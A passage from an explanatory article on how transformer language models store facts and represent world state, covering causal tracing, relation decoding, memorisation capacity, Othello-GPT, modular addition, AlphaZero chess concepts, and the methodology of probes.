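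3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one position and one layer. Everything after that point runs normally.

They repeat the third step at every position in every layer. If restoring an activation raises the probability of "Seattle" again, that activation must have carried enough information to partly recover the answer.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation had a strong effect in two places. One was the last position of the prompt in the final layers, which is expected because the prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring the activation after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. This token is the first position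 where attention can have gathered the whole name.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention parts separately. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an activation at the subject but held the feed-forward layers above it at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Information about the name therefore seems to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before the model can use it to answer. They concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

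Causal tracing finds activations that the answer depends on, but this doesn't necessarily locate the parameters that store the fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues showed this by successfully changing facts through edits to layers other than those that tracing had identified.

### From the subject to the answer

Restoring activations shows where useful information is, but not when it moves. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this movement by blocking it. Only attention carries information between positions, so they set selected attention weights to zero over a few neighbouring layers and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues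 with "Apple".

Applied to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", their findings give this sequence:

1. **Enrich the subject.** In the early and middle layers, the activation at "Tower" fills up with many attributes of the Eiffel Tower, whether or not the prompt asks for them.
2. **Carry the relation.** Information from "is in the city of" reaches the last position.
3. **Extract the attribute.** In the upper layers, attention at the last position picks out from the enriched activation the attribute that fits the relation.

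Geva and colleagues measured the enrichment by converting the activation at the subject's last token into scores for words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers at that position lowered this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention. This fits the key-value interpretation well, although the layers involved are lower than those Meng and colleagues identified.

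The blocking results show the order of the other two steps. Cutting the last position off from the words of the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Cutting it off from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and this effect occurred at later layers.

To study extraction, the researchers checked what each attention layer added to the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer had ranked on average only about 1,000th among the words that the subject's activation favoured, so attention was doing more than passing on the most prominent attribute. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the extraction rate from 68.2% to 30.2%.

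Nearly a third of the prompts do not show this kind of extraction, so the model usually, but not always, recalls a fact through this sequence. The experiments also exclude every prompt that the model got wrong, so they can't show which step fails when recall goes wrong.

Attention heads also hold some of the knowledge. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of a single head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated this kind of analysis across model families and found that early feed-forward layers were central in GPT-type models, but that Qwen models relied more on attention. The claim that facts are stored in feed-forward layers is a fair summary of the older GPT models, which provide most of the evidence, but other transformers may work differently.

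### One map for a whole relation

If the subject's activation already contains the attribute, getting it out might be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the simplest possibility, which is that one fixed formula works for all subjects of a relation:

o ≈ W · s + b.

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation, such as "plays the instrument", but not on the subject, such as Miles Davis.

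They estimated W without training it. They measured how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged the result over eight examples of the relation, and scaled it up by a constant because the raw estimate was too small. Then they applied the formula to other subjects and counted how often it gave the same first token as the model.

The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, its output matched the model's for more than half of the subjects. Adding a fixed vector to s without multiplying by W, as in the older "king" and "queen" arithmetic, did worse. Applying the formula to the subject's vector before the first layers had added information to it also did worse. One can also run the formula backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one calculates the change to s that would turn "trumpet" into "guitar" and adds it to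 s.

The formula failed badly for some relations. For companies and their chief executives, it matched the model's output less than 6% of the time, even though the test included only facts that the model recalled correctly. The model evidently recalls those facts in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues could not predict from the type of relation which method a model would use, because the formula worked for some facts and failed for quite similar ones.

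### Attributes inside the subject's vector

A formula that is derived from eight musicians and works for others can hardly contain a list of who plays what, so for such relations, most of the information must be in the subject's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. It proposes that a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes, and that the feed-forward layer only selects the one relevant to the prompt. The same layer would then work for any set of facts.

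They prove that this is possible in a small model. There are N subjects and R relations, and each relation pairs every subject with an answer at random. The input is a subject and a relation, and the output is the answer. The theorem states that a transformer with one layer can answer all N · R questions correctly with vectors of length

d = 6R · log₂(N) + 1.

The proof builds such a model:

- Every possible answer gets a code of 6 · log₂(N) entries, each +1 or −1. Random codes of this length are very likely to differ enough that the model can't confuse any two.
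- The subject's vector consists of the codes of its R answers, one block after another, followed by a 0.
- The vector for relation number j is all zeros except for the last entry, which is j. Attention adds the two vectors together.
- The feed-forward part gives each block a penalty of twice the distance between its number and j. The right block has a penalty of 0, and every other block has at least 2.

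The feed-forward part then replaces every entry c with

[c − penalty]₊ − [−c − penalty]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into 0. With a penalty of 0, an entry of +1 gives 1 − 0 = 1 and an entry of −1 gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the block stays as it was. With a penalty of 2 or more, both brackets are 0 and the block disappears. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right answer.

Take a million subjects and ten relations, such as birthplace and occupation. The logarithm has base 2, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.93, so

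d ≈ 6 · 10 · 19.93 + 1 ≈ 1,197.

Each code must have a whole number of entries, so an actual model would use 120 per code and 1,201 in all. Vectors in today's models are often longer than that. Doubling the number of subjects would add only 60 entries.

Storing the ten million facts still takes many parameters. Each of the million subjects needs its own vector, so the embedding table has about 1.2 billion entries. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model with a large key-value memory. The facts are stored in the embeddings instead of the feed-forward layer, so looking them up takes less computation.

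Training might not find such a model even though one provably exists, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, vectors of length 128 were enough. The formula gives 1,153, so it is a safe upper limit but far above the minimum. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the other parameters had to store the facts, the models needed vectors of length 512.

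In the most direct test, the researchers took a trained model and drew a new set of random facts. They calculated the vector that would encode each subject's new attributes, put these vectors into the model, and left everything else unchanged, including the feed-forward layer. Without further training, the model answered questions about the new facts with "substantial accuracy". A layer that had memorised the old facts would have done no better than chance. The models with random embeddings did perform at roughly chance, so their feed-forward layers evidently stored facts.

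The mistakes of models that were too small for their facts also support this. With vectors of length 48, the model got 59% of the questions right, and 84% of its wrong answers were another attribute of the right subject. If it had chosen wrong answers at random, 0.37% would have been of this kind. In a model with random embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% were. Ravfogel and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether large models make the same kind of mistake, such as giving a person's birthplace instead of their workplace.

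In the opposite experiment, described in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated the parameters of feed-forward layers directly from a list of facts, without training them. When they replaced the whole feed-forward layer in a one-layer transformer with one built from a different list, the model gave the new facts, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. The facts in that model were clearly stored in the feed-forward layer. A transformer can therefore work either way, and experiments on small models cannot show which way large ones work.

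The evidence for the geometric account is much weaker in pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer from the subject's activation in five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They repeated the test in three of the models on facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text with a database. At the best layer, the probes picked the right first token out of the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The attributes are therefore decodable, but nobody swapped the facts under a frozen layer in these models, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

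The probes also did clearly better in later layers than on the embeddings. This is expected because a name like "Eiffel Tower" has several tokens, and no single row of the embedding table could hold its attributes. Other parameters have to write the attributes into the activation, and switching off the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL removed most of them. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of the same process. Early layers would act as a key-value memory that fills in the subject's attributes, and later layers would select among them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one attention head per relation can make this selection instead of a feed-forward layer, a mechanism closer to the extraction that Geva and colleagues observed.

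### How much fits into a parameter

A finite number of parameters can hold only a finite number of facts, wherever those facts are stored. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this limit using facts about invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work were written in ordinary English sentences.

Because the attributes are random, one can calculate how much information they contain. An employer chosen from 263 possibilities takes log₂(263) ≈ 8 bits, and a birth date with 12 · 28 · 200 possibilities takes about 16. The city of work follows from the employer, so it adds no information. Each person's attributes total about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

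Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or about 25 parameters per person. Even models without feed-forward layers came close, which is further evidence that attention can store facts. Reaching this capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, models stored 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

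When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. Two bits per parameter is therefore what a model can store under good conditions, which rare facts on the open web do not have.

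Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no grammar or meaning, so that a model can do nothing but memorise them. The amount memorised is the number of bits the model saves when it encodes a string:

memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model.

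For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 64 · 11 = 704 bits to encode. If a trained model gives that string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁴, encoding it takes only 104 bits, and the model has memorised the other 600. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

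The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts that the model can supply when given a person's name, although the model also has to learn the surrounding sentences. Morris and colleagues count anything that makes a training string easier to predict, even if no question could elicit it.

A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so for a model with 8 billion parameters the conversion is easy:

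- 2 bits per parameter make 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes of knowledge.
- 3.6 bits per parameter make 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes of memorised data.

The parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at the higher figure, it could memorise only about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't be a compressed copy of its training text.

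Estimates in *Linger and Lose* (2026) suggest that part of the difference comes from the method of counting. The paper applied both methods to the same models, which had learned facts about invented people. At 16-bit precision, the compression method gave between 1.55 and 2.13 times as many bits as counting facts. The ratio of 3.6 to 2, or 1.8, is near the middle of that range. The extra bits were information about particular people beyond the six attributes included in the count of facts.

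Other 2026 results show that neither figure holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model, and measured 2 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both papers describe their results as amounts actually stored, which may be less than the maximum. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion also assumes that it still holds at more than a thousand times the size.

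*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of obscure facts a model can recall to estimate its size when the developer has not published it. It cites a storage capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical basis. That range alone would make the estimate uncertain by a factor of two, and the method would underestimate the size of a model that stores facts it cannot recall.

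## What do models represent besides facts?

The invented people in the capacity experiments had random attributes, so a model could only memorise them. Most training data is more regular, because a process with rules produced it. A model might predict such data better by representing the state and rules of that process, such as the current position on a game board or a method for adding numbers. This internal representation is called a world model. Much of the evidence for world models comes from games and arithmetic, where researchers know the state and rules exactly and can check what they find.

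### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one has to work through all the changes to get the colours on the board from a list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another model, trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games that did open with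 C5, which it could not have memorised.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer of neurons was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. However, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, which is evidence against this.

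In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They labeled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of black and white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white.

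The linear probe does poorly for the same reason as in the example with two coins. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move, so finding its colour means comparing two properties, which a linear probe can't do. Its 75% accuracy is only slightly better than it would get by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. Averaged over a game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so getting those right and guessing the other 34 would give about 47 correct squares, or 73%.

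"Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful labels for predicting moves. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a model with these labels can use one calculation for both. Accordingly, some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching players every turn.

The activations reflect the discs' changes of colour, not just who placed each disc, which is easy to get from the move list. To test this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how well one could predict the board by assuming that no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

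To find out whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues altered it. Suppose Black is to move, D3 is empty, D4 holds a white disc and D5 a black one. Black can play D3 because the move traps D4. If D4 were black, D3 would be legal only if it trapped a disc in another direction. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model finish its prediction. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing move.

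The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 with unedited activations. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for such boards, so this is the best evidence that it computes legal moves from a represented board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by just adding a vector to the activations, using the "mine" and "yours" directions, and averaged 0.10 errors.

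But the represented board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough to find them. Altering the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the model combines the board with shortcuts.

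Language models also represent places and dates in the real world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not trained on. The figure was 84% for the years in which historical figures died, but only 36% for locations within New York City. A probe could do well on the world map even if the model represented only which country each place is in, since the probe could learn where the countries are. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. The probe then placed that country in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates, which they consider weak evidence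 that the model represents geography itself. In a small causal test, fixing one neuron of the 7-billion-parameter version at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

### Addition by rotation

A model can also learn a procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it can't have relied on a memorised table.

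By examining the parameters, the researchers found that the network turns numbers into angles:

1. For a fixed whole number k, called a frequency, the embedding represents each number n as a rotation by k · n/113 of a full turn. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. The attention and feed-forward parts add the two angles. They do this with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and a similar one for the sine.
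3. The output matrix compares the result with the angle of every possible answer c. The score for c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies k.

The cosine is 1 when the angles match and lower otherwise, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 after subtracting 113. With k = 14, the number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The full turns make no difference, so 44/113 is left. In the same way, 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, and the two add up to 66/113. The answer, 37, becomes 518/113 turns, which is 4 full turns and the same 66/113.

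But 29 comes to 67/113 of a turn, so close that its cosine is 0.998. One frequency barely separates the two answers. The network uses five, and wrong answers that do well on one frequency do badly on others:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 29 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
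| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

The table weights all five frequencies equally, which is only roughly true of the real network. Adjacent answers, such as 37 and 38, are not especially easy to confuse.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output sharply increased its loss. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

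For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes it developed the rotation mechanism, but its output gave no sign of this because the memorised answers still interfered and kept accuracy on new sums low. Training included a penalty on large parameters, and accuracy on new sums jumped only once that penalty had removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

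*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the rotation account as established and studies how training produces this mechanism in two-layer networks. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, and some networks without attention use all the distinct frequencies (a clock with 113 hours has 56) instead of a handful.

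### Chess concepts, human and otherwise

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Any human chess concepts in the network's activations can't have come from human players.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for more than 100 chess concepts. Some were simple, such as whether the player to move is in check. Others, such as measures of threats, came from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the network early in its training. From about step 32,000 of a million, their accuracy rose steeply through the network's early layers and levelled off around the tenth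 of 20.

McGrath and colleagues describe this rise as a gain in information that a linear probe can use, since the board already determines whether, say, a player can be mated in one move. The result is a correlation and doesn't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely.

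A probe for a human concept can't find a concept that humans lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore searched without labels. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it rejected, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

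v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is an activation from the chosen line and z⁻ one from a rejected line. The idea is that AlphaZero preferred the first line because it had more of some concept, and that v is the direction of that concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Many vectors can satisfy such conditions, so they chose one with small entries, most of them zero.

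This produced many candidates, including known ideas and patterns specific to a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only new concepts, and a concept counted as new if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector better than activations from human games could. This removed 27% of the remaining candidates.

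Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then took part in a study. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, and the counts below follow from the number of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
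|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. Part of the gain could be chance or practice, since the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty and nobody solved both sets without studying AlphaZero's lines in between. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

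The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. A grandmaster understands both plans, but AlphaZero's judgement of when regrouping matters more seems unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues suggest that learning general rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, makes human players overlook the exceptions. The study is decent evidence that a model's activations can contain chess knowledge that grandmasters lack but can partly learn.

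### Tests that models fail

None of these results shows that a model must have a coherent world model to predict well. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) studied transformers trained on routes through New York, including shortest paths. A model gave good directions, but the street map the researchers recovered from it was incoherent.

A model can give good directions without having a map. The streets leading out of a junction are the same however one got there, so a model with a map should allow the same continuations after every route that ends at that junction. Suppose a model allows a turn onto Broadway after one route to a junction but not after another. No single map is consistent with both answers, but if the model's top suggestion in both cases is to go straight on, and this is correct, a test of its directions won't detect the problem.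 The inconsistency could matter if a road is closed and the model has to continue from a junction it reached by an unusual route.

One reply is that a map recovered from a model's routes can exaggerate rare mistakes. If a model proposes an impossible turn once in a thousand steps, a large enough sample of its routes will contain many streets that don't exist, even though a typical route has no errors. The model's own map may therefore be mostly accurate. Othello-GPT might face the same difficulty, since many orders of moves lead to the same board and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it treats them all alike.

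The other test checks whether a model has learned the laws behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, then tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises instead of reading its activations. They train the model further on a small artificial dataset consistent with a proposed world model, look at its predictions for new cases, and repeat this with many such datasets. If the model has learned the proposed world model, its predictions should follow it even where the few examples allow other answers.

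For Newton's law of gravity, the relevant formula is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A model that had organised its knowledge around this law should need only a few examples of forces to get others right. The transformer predicted orbits very accurately but did not apply Newton's law to new tasks. As *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports, no gravitational force emerged in its internal representations even when a model of about GPT-2's size trained on 20 billion tokens.

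That paper compares the result to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton, who explained them by a force. Kepler's description is enough to continue an orbit, so the training task did not require the model to learn the force. On this view, the failure reflects what the task rewarded rather than a limit on what a transformer can learn. *From Kepler to Newton* looks for the cause in inductive biases, the kinds of solution that a network tends to find when several fit the data. But even if the training task explains the failure, the model's accurate predictions of orbits were no guide to how it would do on a related problem.

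Another possible reply is that the model represents gravity in terms the researchers did not look for. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg give the example of a neuron that tracks the square of a distance. A probe for distance would find it non-linear, although Newton's formula uses the square. This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from a failed probe, as the "mine" and "yours" example shows. It is much weaker against the inductive bias probe, which checks only whether the model's answers follow the law.

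Part of the disagreement is about the term "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a working definition of a world model as a representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition, at least for most positions. The orbit model might also meet it, if the positions and speeds of the planets can be decoded from its activations, while still lacking the law that connects them. The two tests by Vafa and colleagues require more than a decodable state. The street-map test requires the state to be consistent however it is reached, and the orbit test requires the rules to carry over to new tasks.

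The failure on orbits also doesn't show what today's large language models would do. Unlike the orbit model, they were trained on text that includes Newton's law many times, so they can state it when asked. To test whether they also apply it, researchers would have to give them measurements from an unfamiliar system, without mentioning gravity, and check whether their predictions follow the law.

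## How do researchers find out what a model represents?

Most findings so far come from probes or interventions, and both can produce misleadingly impressive results. A probe may succeed by performing a computation that the model never does, and an intervention may change the model's output simply by damaging the model.

### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study networks that classify images. They ran labelled images through a finished network, saved the activations h of one layer, and trained a separate classifier on them:

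prediction = softmax(W · h + b).

Training the probe adjusts only W and b. The network's own parameters stay fixed, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. They trained a separate probe on each of many layers of ResNet-50, a network for recognising photographs. On new images, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer probed. The layers evidently make the information in the photograph easier for a linear probe to use.

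A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how accurate it would be without the trained model. In one dataset of names in text, a probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Even an untrained network can help. When Alain and Bengio passed images of handwritten digits through layers with random parameters, a probe's error fell from 8% to 2%. A probe's success can therefore come partly from the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned.

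### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs could memorise each word's usual label. It would then only need to work out from the activations which word it was labelling.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

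selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it did almost as well on random ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method for limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

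Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that a representation can't contribute anything to a task with random labels.

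High selectivity can also mislead, because a comparison with random labels doesn't show whether a probe detects the intended property or a different one correlated with it. In the clinical study, a probe that detected only whether a physician had written the case would still have done far better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

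A better control leaves the suspected shortcut in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising their position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so their scores did not come from position alone. The equivalent in the clinical study would be to shuffle the labels separately within the physician's cases and within the real patient messages.

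### Counting the effort as well as the errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

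L = t · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over all labels after the first block,

where t is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each to encode because no probe has been trained yet. If the activations represent the property clearly, the next 400 might take 0.2 bits each and the last 500 only 0.1, for a total of 100 + 80 + 50 = 230 bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, those figures might be 0.9 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 100 + 360 + 250 = 710. The final probes could still be similarly accurate. The method resembles the estimate of epiplexity, which also adds up a learner's losses before it has found the pattern.

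On ELMo's first layer, a flexible probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had a shorter description length, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also found that description length, unlike accuracy, hardly changed with the size of the probe. The method remains in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

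The result for the lowest layer shows why a probe needs a baseline that sees only the input. ELMo's vectors in that layer do not yet depend on the surrounding words, so a classifier can get 93.7% of the tags right from each word alone. The model's processing of the sentence accounts for at most the remaining few points of accuracy. If a classifier that reads only the text does as well as the probe, the activations may just be preserving the text. That classifier should be about as powerful as the probe, because a powerful enough classifier could work out from the text anything that the activations contain.

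### From decodable to used

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that a property is decodable. Suppose the property varies along a direction v, and the later layers read the activation x through a matrix W for which v · W = 0. Then

(x + c · v) · W = x · W

for every number c. A probe can read c perfectly, but the model's output can't depend on it. Real models probably ignore few directions so completely, but the later layers need not use everything in the residual stream.

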